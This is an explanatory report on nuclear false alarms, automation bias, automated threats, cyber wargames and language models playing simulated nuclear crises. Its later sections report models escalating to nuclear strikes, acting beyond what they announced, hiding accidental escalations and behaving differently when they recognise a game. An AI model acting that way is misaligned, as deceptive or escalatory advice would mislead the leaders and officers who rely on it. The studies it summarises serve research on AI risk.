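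The popular story that Petrov single-handedly prevented a nuclear war is probably wrong. At least three levels of command stood between his bunker and a decision, and Soviet plans at the time relied on absorbing an attack before retaliating. If everyone had believed the alarm, the result would most likely have been a preliminary order to make the forces ready. That would still have been dangerous in a tense year, because American intelligence might have noticed the preparations. The Soviet Union apparently responded to the error by adding a satellite that viewed the same missile fields from a very different angle, so that sunlight could not disrupt both views at once.

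On 25 January 1995, scientists launched a large research rocket from the Norwegian coast to study the northern lights. It looked to Russian radar crews like a missile from an American submarine. The mistake was due to an administrative failure rather than a sensor fault, since Norway had notified Russia weeks earlier but the notice had not reached the crews. The alarm reached President Boris Yeltsin, who said the next day that he had used his nuclear briefcase for the first time. The radars showed within minutes that the rocket was not heading for Russia. There is less evidence about this case than about the American ones, because Russia has released nothing like Brown's memos. Some specialists doubt that Yeltsin came close to a decision.

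### Missing alarms and the part luck played

Even the American record is incomplete. Historians learned of the May 1980 alarm only when the National Security Archive published Brown's memo in 2012. Before June 1980 NORAD kept no records of false data from its own computers and communications equipment, though its spokesmen guessed that such errors happened two or three times a year. Outsiders know about Soviet alarms mostly from interviews and memoirs, and know almost nothing about any false alarms in China, India or Pakistan.

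The existing accounts also conflict. Kimball (2019) wrote that American bombers and missiles went on full alert in November 1979, while Brown told Carter that no nuclear forces had raised their alert level. According to a later National Security Archive posting, NORAD concluded eight minutes after the warning appeared that an attack was under way, which is hard to reconcile with Brown's six minutes. Brown's version deserves more weight because he was writing less than two weeks after the event and had the staff reports, but he was defending his department's system. A famous story about the same alarm, in which Brzezinski was about to wake Carter when he learned it was false, may confuse two incidents.

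The four false alarms that people caught are too few to show how reliably people catch them. If each alarm had carried a 53 percent chance of ending in a launch, there would still have been a 5 percent chance of getting through all four. Nobody thinks the risk was that high, but that judgment depends on what is known about the procedures, because four successes alone cannot rule it out. The record also favors successes, since a false alarm that ended in a launch would have been much harder for historians to study.

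Timing may have helped. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* notes that relations between Washington and Moscow were fairly calm in November 1979, so officers were sceptical from the start. The Stanford political scientist Scott Sagan, whose work the National Security Archive summarises, argues that the same alarm during a crisis or a Soviet missile test might have led officers to launch the bombers or do something worse.

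### What an alarm is worth

Sagan's point follows from Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability in the light of new evidence. Let $q$ be the chance of an attack on a given day before any alarm, $d$ the chance that the system detects a real attack, and $f$ the chance of a false alarm on a day without one. The chance that an alarm means an attack is

$$P = \frac{dq}{dq + f(1-q)}$$

Nobody knows the true value of $q$, so these numbers are only illustrative. Suppose that the chance of an attack on any day is one in a million, that the system detects 99 percent of attacks, and that it gives a false alarm on one day in 10,000, or about once in 27 years.

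| Situation | Chance that the alarm is real |
|---|---|
| Peacetime, one sensor | 1% |
| Peacetime, one sensor with a tenth as many false alarms | 9% |
| Crisis with a 1-in-1,000 daily chance of attack, original sensor | 91% |
| Peacetime, two independent sensors that both give the alarm | 99% |
| Peacetime, two sensors that share every flaw | 1% |

A single alarm from a sensor that very rarely errs is almost certainly false in peacetime but probably real in a crisis. The danger is that leaders can misjudge $q$. If the true chance of attack is still one in a million but frightened leaders put it at one in a thousand, an alarm will make them 91 percent sure of an attack that has only a 1 percent chance of being real.

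Adding a second sensor helps far more than improving the first one, as long as their errors are independent. But if even one in every 100 of the first sensor's false alarms has a cause that also affects the second, the 99 percent falls to about 49 percent.

The American officers of 1979 and 1980 used the same logic in reverse, dismissing the alarms because other sensors had detected nothing. According to *False alarm, nuclear danger*, the satellites' most important function up to 2000 was to assure leaders that nobody had launched. With the illustrative numbers, if one sensor raises an alarm and the other detects nothing, the chance of attack is 1 in 10,000 in peacetime but 9 percent in the crisis, which a president might find much harder to dismiss.

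Actual false alarms were more common than the example assumes. Between January 1979 and June 1980, duty officers held 147 conferences on detections that might have threatened North America. Four of those events went on to a threat assessment conference, or one every 137 days. At that rate, with the same one-in-a-million chance of attack, only about one threat assessment conference in 7,400 would concern a real attack. So people routinely did most of the filtering.

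### What AI could have caught

AI would have added little in 1979 or 1980. In 1979, any program that compared NORAD's display with the raw sensor data would have exposed the test scenario. In 1980, ordinary error-checking code, which NORAD added afterwards, could have caught the stray twos. In 1995, software that matched radar tracks against foreign launch notices might have identified the Norwegian rocket, but only if someone had entered the notice.

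AI can help more with sorting the many harmless events. In the same 18 months, American officers held 3,703 routine conferences about things such as natural heat sources and changes to the sensors. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes software that the defence company Northrop Grumman was developing in 2024 to reduce false missile tracks, using an object's speed, shape and altitude. Other tools could compare an infrared signal with those of known missiles, or detect a failing sensor. Such tools have plenty of data to learn from. *False Missile Alerts* (Brown, 1980) counted 50 to 60 Soviet test launches a year.

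Those tests provide examples of launches but not of a large attack. The 1979 alarm illustrates Horowitz's warning about learning from simulations. The false data came from a simulated attack, so a model trained on similar simulations might well have classified it as a perfect match for a real one. Agahi points out that detecting a launch is easier than deciding whether it is a threat, which depends on political and military context that the software may lack.

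Automated warning is also weak at handling unfamiliar events. The Soviet system already used computers to classify what its satellites detected. The satellites had entered full service only in 1983, so a model's training data might not have included a reflection like the one that September. Petrov had not encountered one either, but he could ask whether an attack with five missiles made sense. His reasoning could also have failed, since a small strike aimed at Moscow's leaders might have looked much the same.

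AI could also undermine the independence of the sensors. In the American system, a person can see when satellites show missiles and radar does not. A model that combines both into one estimate may hide that disagreement, and an error in the model would affect the data from every sensor at once, as would an intruder who spoofed the combined feed. Hays asks how planners should weigh data from large numbers of cheaper satellites that have not passed the strict certification that nuclear systems require, and how to ensure that the AI tools that help combine it are safe. AI can still combine the data safely if officers keep a separate, unprocessed feed from each sensor, as SAC and the Pentagon did in 1979.

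### Spending the minutes saved

Hays suggests that clearer warning data could leave time for longer conferences with more people. If AI cut the officers' assessment in the timeline from six minutes to one, it would save no time for a land-based missile, because they would still finish when the radar confirms the launch at minute 15. For the submarine missile, they would finish at minute 5 instead of minute 8, which is the last moment for an order.

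The large time savings come from not waiting for the radar. If leaders trusted an AI's reading of the satellite data alone, they would have 22 minutes instead of 10 to decide how to respond to a land-based missile, but their evidence would be much weaker. In the peacetime example, an alarm from two independent sensors is 99 percent likely to be real, while an alarm from a single sensor with a tenth of the usual false alarm rate is only 9 percent likely to be real.

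The better satellite data would do only good if leaders still used those 22 minutes to wait for the radar, but the record gives some reason to doubt that they always would. In the 1950s and 1960s the United States kept some nuclear-armed bombers in the air at all times. Brown explained that better warning had allowed SAC to keep them on the ground, but that crews then had to respond to any sign of attack, however unlikely. That was probably a good trade, since crews starting engines on a runway are less dangerous than armed bombers constantly in flight. But the military had used its extra warning time to adopt a posture that depended on the warning. According to the National Security Archive, Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, believed that safeguards weakened in the late 1970s once war plans included launching while under attack.

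A more accurate system could make a mistaken launch more likely. Suppose leaders distrust the system in the example, which gives a false alarm every 27 years, and would act on one false alarm in 1,000. They would launch by mistake about once in 27,000 years. A system with a tenth as many false alarms would give one every 274 years. If its good record led them to act on one in 50, they would launch by mistake about once in 14,000 years. Greater accuracy reduces the risk only if trust grows more slowly than accuracy, and experiments on automation bias offer evidence on whether it does.

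Fast warning systems on both sides could also react to each other. After the 1980 alarms, reporters asked Pentagon officials whether Soviet officers might detect an American alert and raise their own alert level, leading each side to keep responding to the other. One official could only hope that Soviet safeguards were as good as American ones. On 3 June, SAC's crews spent half an hour in their aircraft, long enough for the Soviets to notice. A quicker system would give people less time to stop the escalation.

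The cases support using AI to dismiss false alarms and check equipment, while still requiring a separate sensor and a person to confirm an attack. However, software that dismisses alarms will sometimes dismiss a warning of a real attack. A missed warning is most dangerous for states that doubt they could retaliate after a first strike, and Horowitz expects these states to be the most tempted by automation.

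Paul Scharre and Michael Depp argued in 2024 that AI in the nuclear chain of command brings both opportunities and risks, and they called for nuclear states to commit to human control. In *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (2026), they largely kept this argument but revised their view of how fast AI is entering nuclear command. They found that nuclear uses of AI were "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon, which was concentrating on planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office work. Some nuclear projects continued, such as AI for the cybersecurity of command networks. They considered China's public agreement with the United States on human control, in November 2024, a valuable first step that left much to do.

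AI may soon play a larger role in early warning. Agahi reports that the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit, which adapts commercial technology for military use, has announced plans for AI that would combine satellite, radar and intelligence data to identify missile threats and find connections that human analysts might miss.

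## Experiments on how people respond to automated warnings and threats

Whether more accurate warning software prevents mistaken launches depends on how much officers trust it. Researchers have measured this kind of trust, but using pictures of aircraft rather than nuclear alarms. They have also tested whether people give in more readily to a nuclear threat if a machine would carry it out, and studied what wargame players do when they think they can disable a rival's nuclear command.

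### Friend or enemy in ten seconds

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023; final journal version 2024) reports a 2022 survey experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. An AI or a human analyst then usually gave an opinion, and participants could change their answer. The researchers varied whether the advice was right and whether they described the adviser as thoroughly tested or still in testing.

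People who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to reject its advice. Those who knew a little were the most prone to automation bias, and the tendency levelled off among those with the most background. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which beginners overrate their own understanding. The results for the group with the most background do not describe experts, because only 25 of the 9,000 participants correctly answered the survey's questions about how AI works. A high background score mostly reflected using AI and hearing about it.

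Soldiers may respond to AI advice differently from civilians. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compares 236 West Point cadets, who did the same task in May 2025, with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. In the easier rounds, where a careful look was enough to get the right answer, the cadets followed wrong AI advice about 8 percent of the time and the civilians about 18 percent, after adjustment for age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI. The cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often for a well-tested adviser as for one still in testing, while this made little difference to the civilians.

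Military training may explain the gap, but the comparison can't isolate its effect because the groups differed in other ways. The cadets were tested three years later than the civilians, who came from nine countries. The cadets also got 77 percent of practice rounds right, while the civilians got 52 percent, which is close to chance. Someone who is guessing has little reason to stick with a first answer, so some of the civilians' switching may have been sensible.

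Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice, an error called algorithm aversion, in about 45 percent of the easier rounds with an AI adviser. That figure is probably too high because it seems to include rounds in which the AI agreed with a participant's correct first answer, leaving nothing to change. The number of rounds they counted nearly equals the total number of easier rounds with AI advice.

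Both kinds of error have killed people. According to Kahn and colleagues, the crew of the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 after rejecting the combat system's correct identification of the plane as civilian. Horowitz and Kahn recount that faults in the Patriot missile system's automated identification contributed to two accidents in 2003 that killed three people.

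The cadets trusted a well-tested adviser only slightly more, and a rise in trust that small would not cancel out the benefit of a tenfold cut in false alarms. But the "well-tested" label gave no error rate, and the experiment lasted only ten rounds, while a warning officer might watch a system be right for years. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with ones whose accuracy varied. The experiments also tested only whether people accept a wrong answer, not whether they overlook a danger that the machine fails to flag, which is the main risk with software that dismisses alarms.

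### Threats that nobody can withdraw

Automation also affects whether a rival believes a nuclear threat. A leader who threatens a nuclear-armed state to seize territory is hard to believe, because carrying out the threat would invite devastating retaliation. Schelling compared such standoffs to the game of chicken, in which two drivers speed toward each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who visibly throws away the steering wheel can no longer swerve, so the other driver must do so to avoid a crash. Handing the launch decision to a computer could make a threat credible in the same way, because the computer would launch even if doing so was suicidal.

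Suppose a government expects to lose $V$ by backing down and $H$ if the rival uses nuclear weapons, and puts the chance of nuclear use at $c$ if it stands firm. It should back down when

$$c > \frac{V}{H}$$

If $H$ is 20 times $V$, the threshold is 5 percent. A leader whom everyone suspects of bluffing may fall below it, while a machine certain to fire when it detects a violation would be far above it.

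The commitment is both persuasive and dangerous because nobody may be able to stop the machine, even if it makes a mistake or the leader has second thoughts. If both rivals gave up control, neither could back down. In 1979 and 1980, the United States held a threat assessment conference every 137 days on average. At that rate, a machine that fired at every such alarm would have about a 20 percent chance of starting a nuclear war by mistake during a 30-day crisis.

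The Soviet Union built its partly automated Perimeter system to guarantee retaliation. *Delegating Destruction* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) tested whether automation could help an aggressor. In its scenario, set in 2030, Russia has invaded Estonia, and Vladimir Putin threatens to fire at least one nuclear weapon at Britain or other European countries if NATO uses missiles or strike aircraft against Russian forces there. In one version, Putin decides whether to launch. In the other, an AI system will launch automatically if Russia's early-warning sensors detect such an attack. British and American intelligence agencies confirm that this system is on.

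The researchers ran the experiment three times. Members of the public each read one version, while members of parliament (MPs) read both, in random order, because there were too few to split into groups. The table shows how the answers changed when the threat was automated.

| | 800 members of the public, 2023 | About 1,060 members of the public, 2024 | 117 MPs, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived chance that Russia would carry out the threat | up 12.3 points | up | up 0.6 points, not significant |
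| Willingness to defy the threat | down | down, not significant | down about 9 points |
| Perceived chance of accidental nuclear use | up 13 points | up | up 1.6 points, not significant |

In the 2023 survey, 20 percent of those who read about the automated threat strongly opposed defying it, compared with 10.9 percent of those who read that Putin would decide. The 2024 surveys dropped a sentence saying that a computer would make the final decision, which weakened the contrast between the versions. No effect was significant in all three samples. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) wrote in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, an article for the website War on the Rocks, that automated threats were more credible and made respondents more willing to back down. That describes the 2023 survey well, but the MPs did not find the automated threat more credible.

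About ten MPs became unwilling to defy Russia when the threat was automated, even though MPs on average put the chance of nuclear use at about 39 percent with or without automation. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest two explanations, neither of which the experiment tested. MPs may have been less sure of their estimate when they could not bargain with whoever controlled the weapons, or they may have thought that backing down would be easier to explain to voters if the threat came from an unprecedented machine.

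A leader can also make a threat more believable by making it explicit, without automation. *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz 2025), an earlier version of the study, reports that MPs first read a vague warning that did not mention nuclear weapons and put the chance of nuclear use at 34.3 percent. Their estimate was 38.5 percent after an explicit threat in which Putin kept the decision, and automation raised it only to 39.1 percent. An aggressor would therefore gain little credibility with these politicians by accepting automation's risk of an accidental launch.

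The scenario also left no doubt that the government had given up control. In practice, a government can announce this while secretly keeping an override, and its rival may suspect as much, which would probably weaken the threat. If the British public had thought there was only an even chance that the system was on, the gain of 12.3 points might have been closer to six.

### When players hold the key to a rival's arsenal

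The survey participants faced someone else's threat, whereas the 580 players in *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023) acted as government cabinets. Each of the 115 teams, usually of four to six people, led a nuclear state whose equally strong rival had stirred up an uprising in a border region. Most teams then played a more violent crisis, in which the rival invaded and considered using nuclear weapons first.

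The researchers randomly gave some teams an "exploit", a cyberweapon that would probably stop the rival from launching its nuclear weapons. Some teams learned they had a "vulnerability", meaning the rival had such a weapon against them. Others had both or neither.

| Team had | Nuclear alert during the uprising | Used the exploit during the invasion | Used nuclear weapons during the invasion |
|---|---|---|---|
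| Exploit only | 41% | 82% | 21% |
| Exploit and vulnerability | 38% | 92% | 11% |
| Vulnerability only | 28% | not given one | 0% |
| Neither | 28% | not given one | 0% |

No team used nuclear weapons during the uprising. If the four groups were about equal in size, the percentages for the invasion correspond to roughly six teams and three teams using nuclear weapons. A split of nine to none between teams with and without an exploit would arise by chance only about three times in 1,000, so the exploit probably made nuclear use more likely. The difference between six and three could easily be due to chance.

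The exploit also encouraged other attacks. During the invasion, 43 teams planned strikes on the rival's nuclear forces or command, and 39 of them included the exploit, 19 in combination with other means such as air strikes. Just over 30 percent of the teams that had no exploit wrote one into their plans anyway. The cards describing the exploit and the vulnerability used nearly identical wording about how well the weapon would work and how long it might last, but Schneider and colleagues found that players tended to emphasize their own weapon and downplay the rival's.

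As deterrence theory predicts, the teams that thought they could disarm their rival were the most likely to strike. The theory also predicts that a weaker state will put its missiles on hair-trigger alert, but the teams with only a vulnerability were the least likely to go on alert during the invasion, while almost 90 percent of the teams with an exploit did. Among players on the vulnerability-only teams, 60 percent said during the uprising that their weakness made them more restrained with nuclear weapons, and 48 percent said so during the invasion. Some doubted that the weapons would work.

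Fear also led, more slowly, to a more worrying result. Many vulnerable teams chose to let junior commanders launch nuclear weapons, or to automate the launch, so that a cyberattack could not prevent retaliation. One team ordered commanders to respond with nuclear weapons even to a successful cyberattack on its command network, and planned to tell the rival. These players had worked out for themselves that they might deter a rival by giving up their own ability to back down. Their choice also fits Horowitz's expectation that automation will most tempt states that doubt they could retaliate after a nuclear attack.

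The game did not include AI, and its exploit was unrealistically powerful. Schneider and colleagues deliberately modelled a worst case, which would require a highly centralised command network with few backups. They recommend spreading such networks out so that attackers are less confident. Schneider (2026) has since argued that centralised command nodes can create incentives for deliberate nuclear escalation.

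A rival's general progress in AI may matter much less than a specific weapon does. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* describes randomised crisis games held in early 2023 with players who had at least ten years of national security experience. The rival's level of AI had no observable effect on the players' strategy.

### From players to presidents

None of these experiments gave a warning of nuclear attack to someone who could respond to it. The aircraft task most resembles a warning officer's work, but its participants worked alone and lost nothing by being wrong. During the false alarms of 1979 and 1980, American officers could consult colleagues and separate sensors. Horowitz and Kahn defend testing the public on the grounds that fairly junior personnel identify aircraft, but that argument doesn't apply to a president deciding whether to launch.

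Politicians often respond to survey experiments much like the public. Schwartz and Horowitz cite a review of 162 paired experiments in which the effects on the two groups were in the same direction more than 98 percent of the time. But in their own study, MPs and the public differed on whether automation made the threat more credible. Supporting defiance of Russia in a survey is also different from having to order it.

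Low stakes could distort the answers in either direction, by making people too brave about defying a threat or too casual about nuclear use. The MPs' estimate of 39 percent was at least plausible. According to press reports cited by Schwartz and Horowitz, American intelligence agencies once put the chance of Russian nuclear use as high as 50 percent if Russia's lines in southern Ukraine collapsed. But a real government can be harder to frighten than a survey suggests. In 1999 Pakistan sent troops into Indian-held Kashmir, hoping that its nuclear weapons would make India accept the new situation, but India fought back.

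Unlike the surveys, the wargame included argument among advisers. One player wrote of being "overruled and impeached" for pushing to use nuclear weapons. An American president has sole authority to order a launch and faces no such vote, which is one reason not to treat the 21 percent as a forecast of what leaders would do.

The players' overconfidence in their own exploit is more likely to carry over to real leaders. Nuclear and cyber experts used the exploit, as did students and other lay players, and players were more drawn to it as the crisis got worse. They learned of the exploit from a neutral card that mentioned its uncertainties, whereas a leader might learn of one from the agency that built it.

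## Simulated nuclear crises played by language models

Language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, may help prepare a leader's briefing in a future nuclear crisis. No nuclear state says it will let such a model decide on a launch, but a model can still influence the decision. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (Elbaum and Panter, 2025) gives the example of an officer at US European Command who enters data on Russian troop movements and asks for ways to deter Moscow. If the officer passes on only the options the model suggested, the leader may never hear of any others. Models could also summarise intelligence or predict an adversary's next move. *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war* (Slovic and Lin, 2026) warns that such systems could amplify human blind spots and overwhelm leaders with information.

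In 2024, Rivera and colleagues had five language models play eight invented countries for 14 simulated days, and all five escalated, sometimes suddenly. Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national security experts in a US-China wargame without nuclear options and found that the models could be more aggressive. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes similar 2025 results from 12 newer models. Work published in 2026 added real countries, many repeats of the same question, and longer games in which players remember each other's moves.

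### Twenty-one games on a thirty-step ladder

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers, loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one game against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

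On each turn, a model assessed the situation and predicted its rival's move. It then announced an action and chose one, which could differ from the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time. Payne adapted the 30 options from the "escalation ladder" of the Cold War strategist Herman Kahn. Eight were concessions, one returned all forces to their starting positions, 11 were diplomatic, economic or conventional military pressure, and 10 were nuclear. Payne gave each option a value, from -95 for complete surrender to 1,000 for a nuclear attack on the rival's capital and cities, but showed the models only the descriptions. The first nuclear signal had a value of 125, and the first tactical nuclear strike, against a military target, had a value of 450.

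The seven scenarios were a test of an alliance, two contests between a rising and a declining power, a race for minerals, fear of a first strike, a threat to the regime and a standoff like the one over Berlin. The last four had deadlines of 12 to 20 turns. Any nuclear action carried a 5 to 15 percent risk of an accident that moved it one to three steps up the escalation ladder. Only the side that had the accident knew it was unintended.

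Nuclear threats in the games usually did not make a rival back down. Opponents de-escalated after 25 percent of the 268 nuclear-level actions, and after 18 percent of those at or above the tactical threshold. Payne's appendix lists only 28 actions at or above that threshold and puts the rate at 14 percent, or four cases; one more case would have made it 18 percent. With so few cases, the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 5 to 32 percent, so the games do not establish that these actions worked less well than lesser nuclear threats.

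No model chose any of the eight concessions. Accidents happened in 18 of the 21 games, and no model told its rival that an escalation had been unintended, although the models were prompted to consider doing so.

The study's most quoted figure, 95 percent, is used for two different results. *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises*, King's College London's announcement, uses it for nuclear signals and threats. Payne also reports tactical nuclear use in 95 percent of games, or 20 of 21. But that count appears to include every choice at 450 or above, and two of the higher steps only threaten an attack on cities. Payne mentions three cases in which a player made such a threat before anyone had used a nuclear weapon, so the share of games with an actual strike may be somewhat lower.

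### Three styles of play

| | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wins without a deadline | 6 of 6 | 0 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| Wins with a deadline | 2 of 6 | 6 of 8 | 3 of 8 |
| Actions close to what it had announced | 72% | 75% | 50% |
| Reached 450 or higher | 86% | 64% | 79% |
| Deliberately chose all-out nuclear war | never | never | once |

The wins do not include games between copies of the same model. Claude usually did what it had announced when the stakes were low, but in the middle of the ladder it went further than announced 70 percent of the time. Its highest step was usually 850, a threat against the rival's major cities.

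GPT-5.2 was restrained when it had no deadline, and its rivals took advantage of that. With a deadline, the median of the highest step it reached rose from 175 to 900. In one game, it was behind on the last turn of the race for minerals, ordered a tactical nuclear strike because "the alternative is certain strategic defeat", and won. Two of its games ended in all-out nuclear war, but only because accidents escalated the lesser attack or threat it had chosen. Gemini was the least predictable and launched an all-out attack on the fourth turn of a first-strike scenario.

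Payne suspects that GPT-5.2's restraint comes from training in which people rate a model's answers, and that a deadline can override that restraint. Payne acknowledges that outsiders cannot prove this. The scenarios with deadlines also had different stories, some of them much more alarming than the stories without deadlines. According to the prompt for the first-strike scenario, success required "decisive nuclear action".

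The scoring encouraged escalation too. Whichever side took the higher step gained territory in proportion to the gap, and a large enough lead won the game. Nuclear war destroyed a player's forces but did not directly reduce its territory. The game had little equivalent to $D$, the damage from retaliation, which is the main deterrent to an attacker in Tan's formula for a first strike. A model that answered a nuclear strike with a concession would usually have lost territory, so the low rate of de-escalation partly reflects the rules.

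League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, got a very different result with looser rules, which let players write their own moves instead of picking from a menu. Their AI players, two nuclear states with a border dispute, avoided war when they could set their own goals, even after one side received extra tactical weapons. The players used nuclear weapons only after the researchers told the side with the extra weapons to settle the dispute on its terms. League and Dawson suspect this objective caused the escalation, while Ankit Panda and Andrew Reddie, whom they quote, blame training texts that contain far more about coercion than about de-escalation. Each version was run only a few times, which is too few to separate the two explanations, and both could be right.

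### The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark

In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) asked models single questions instead of having them play a long game. Two international relations specialists wrote 151 scenarios, which the researchers expanded into 9,514 prompts by adding sentences and varying which real country was seeking advice. Eight American and Chinese models answered each prompt five times, with the options in a new random order each time, giving about 380,000 answers. Since the questions have no correct answer, the researchers measured only how often each model chose each option, weighting every scenario equally.

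| Type of scenario | Number | Options | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Escalation | 76 | No escalation, conventional threat, conventional force, nuclear threat, nuclear use | Nuclear threat or use in 8% (ERNIE) to 23% (GLM) of answers |
| Arms control | 25 | Cooperate or not | Declined in 41% (ERNIE) to 72% (GLM) |
| Non-proliferation | 25 | No, middle or high intervention against another state's nuclear programme | Middle option in 51% (Claude) to 67% (GPT-5.2) |
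| Proliferation | 25 | Seek nuclear weapons or not | Advised against in 99% to 100% |

Nearly all the nuclear choices in the escalation scenarios were threats. No model recommended using a nuclear weapon in more than 2 percent of its answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did.

The answers often varied between runs of the same prompt. All five runs agreed on only 43 percent of the escalation prompts, and on 24 percent some runs chose a nuclear option while others did not. An officer who asked the model only once would not know that its answer could change.

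The models' advice also depended on which country they were advising. They chose a nuclear option in 31 percent of answers for North Korea and 10 percent for the United States. Jensen and colleagues don't call this bias, because states have different doctrines and some openly plan to threaten nuclear use early. Describing the situation as a threat to survival and mentioning a nuclear strike as an option had a smaller effect, at most 8 percentage points.

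On arms-control questions, the models advised the United States, China and Russia against cooperation in 60 to 65 percent of answers. The yes-or-no format probably exaggerates their opposition, because it leaves out conditional cooperation, which real negotiators could usually choose. When the researchers added "None of the above" to a sample of these questions, the models picked it 14 times out of 24, and each time proposed cooperating on certain conditions.

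### One model in three tests

In both the game and the benchmark, models threatened nuclear attack much more readily than they carried it out. About nine in ten of the 268 nuclear-level actions in Payne's game were below the tactical threshold. In both studies, a model's restraint in one setting also didn't carry over to others. Claude was among the least forceful models in the benchmark's escalation scenarios, but it declined arms control more often than five of the other seven models.

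The two studies have conflicting results on how often models would use nuclear weapons. GPT-5.2 is the only model tested in both, and it was also one of nine models tested in a third experiment, *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026).

| Task for GPT-5.2 | Nuclear choices |
|---|---|
| Lead a state for up to 40 turns, no deadline (Payne) | Reached 450 or higher in 17% of games |
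| Lead a state with a deadline of 12 to 20 turns (Payne) | Reached 450 or higher in every game |
| Advise a real country on a single decision (Jensen and colleagues) | Threat in 15% of answers, use in less than 0.01% |
| Advise a player who must win a board game against a rival that can't retaliate (Touchent) | Launched in 93% to 100% of runs |

The situation and instructions must account for most of the gap, even though one study counts games and the other counts single answers. A game lasts about 16 turns on average, which gives more chances for a strike, but at the benchmark's rate of less than one in 10,000, the chance of at least one strike in 16 turns is still below 0.2 percent. Touchent's experiment also shows that a launch does not require a long game, since it asked for only one decision.

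### Short changes to the prompt

Elbaum and Panter found that small changes can also reduce escalation. They reran part of the 2024 wargame with a small model, Mistral-7B. Asking it to think about ways to de-escalate before acting cut its average escalation score by 57 percent, and the share of games with nuclear actions fell from about six in ten to none. Lowering the "temperature", a setting that controls how random the model's answers are, cut the score by 48 percent. Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict such models in national security are premature.

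Their result shows that a careful user can get calmer answers, but they did not measure whether the simulated countries achieved their other goals, so they can't say whether the advice was better. A prompt can also have the opposite effect by accident. Touchent gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 a scenario in which its side was already winning, and the model launched in 40 percent of runs. Adding an instruction to write out all its analysis in English raised the rate to 93 percent. When the instruction specified Japanese instead, with the rest of the prompt still in English, the rate was 37 percent. A staff officer would have no obvious reason to expect either change.

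Models may also respond differently because they recognise that they are in a game. In Payne's simulation, GPT-5.2 described territory as "the only victory metric", which is how a player thinks about points. Several of the nine models Touchent tested refused to answer a direct question about launching a nuclear strike, but all nine answered when the same decision was a move in a board game. The benchmark had only six refusals in about 380,000 answers, even though its prompts included real countries and requests for advice on nuclear decisions. A model's behaviour in a game is therefore weak evidence of how it would respond to a real emergency, though it may be better evidence of how it would respond if an officer presented the emergency as a planning exercise.

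The lack of real stakes is a smaller problem here than in wargames with human players, because a model advising a real government would have no family or country to lose either. But these studies leave out the people who would receive its advice, and who would have both to lose. Payne's players could not consult an ally or ask an adviser to check a doubtful report, and the benchmark's fixed options did not include asking for more information.

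OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have released newer models than the ones Payne tested. Payne saw similar styles in an earlier study of simpler games, where older Gemini models were ruthless and OpenAI's were cooperative. This is some evidence that such tendencies persist across model versions. But Gemini 3 Flash was unpredictable in Payne's tests, while the related Gemini 3.1 Pro gave the most consistent escalation answers in the benchmark. A government would therefore have to test the exact version it used, with its own instructions and documents.

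Such tests can measure how often a given model recommends a nuclear threat in a fixed situation and what changes its answer, but they cannot predict what a government would do. *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026), which studies models in simpler strategic games, likewise does not claim that they behave as human leaders or states do. Matlin (2026), in *Position*, argues that no wargame run with language models should inform military planning or crisis response without a safety case that others can audit, and that for now such games are best used to find faults in the models. Jensen and colleagues want experts to answer the same 151 scenarios, which would show whether the models are unusually aggressive. They also want researchers to test whether a model's advice changes what people decide.

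## Evidence on cyber intrusion and deepfakes in nuclear crises

Leaders in a nuclear crisis depend on their command networks (NC3) for warnings and orders. An intruder in those networks could try to block the orders, which would lower $c$, the share of surviving weapons that receive a launch order. An intruder could also corrupt the warnings. Someone without access to the networks could still try to mislead leaders with a fabricated video. American officials have worried about intruders since the 1983 film *WarGames*, in which a teenager hacks into a nuclear command system. According to *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, 2026), the film led President Reagan to order the Pentagon's first study of such weaknesses.

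### Old circuits and shared networks

American NC3 has more than 150 component systems. The armed services built them piecemeal over decades, and the last major upgrade was in the 1980s, according to *The United States' Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations* (Cortino and Murphy, 2026). Together, the systems must always deliver a president's launch order and never let anyone else cause a launch. These demands are in tension because each extra check on who sent an order helps keep intruders out but could also block a real order.

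The Pentagon is now replacing old analogue parts of NC3 with digital ones. Hays expects this to make the system faster and more resilient, but also to introduce cyber and supply-chain weaknesses that the old equipment did not have. Some links already run over commercial infrastructure. Cortino and Murphy add that the new communications rely on internet-like networks, which may not have been proven to work in all the conditions a nuclear war would create.

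Digital technology makes some parts of nuclear warning systems harder to attack. The United States once relied on a few warning satellites, and losing them would have been devastating. It now combines data from many kinds of sensor, so an intruder would need a separate way into each, and software can discard readings that disagree with the rest. But the data flow into a few processing centres, which Schneider considers much more tempting targets than any single sensor.

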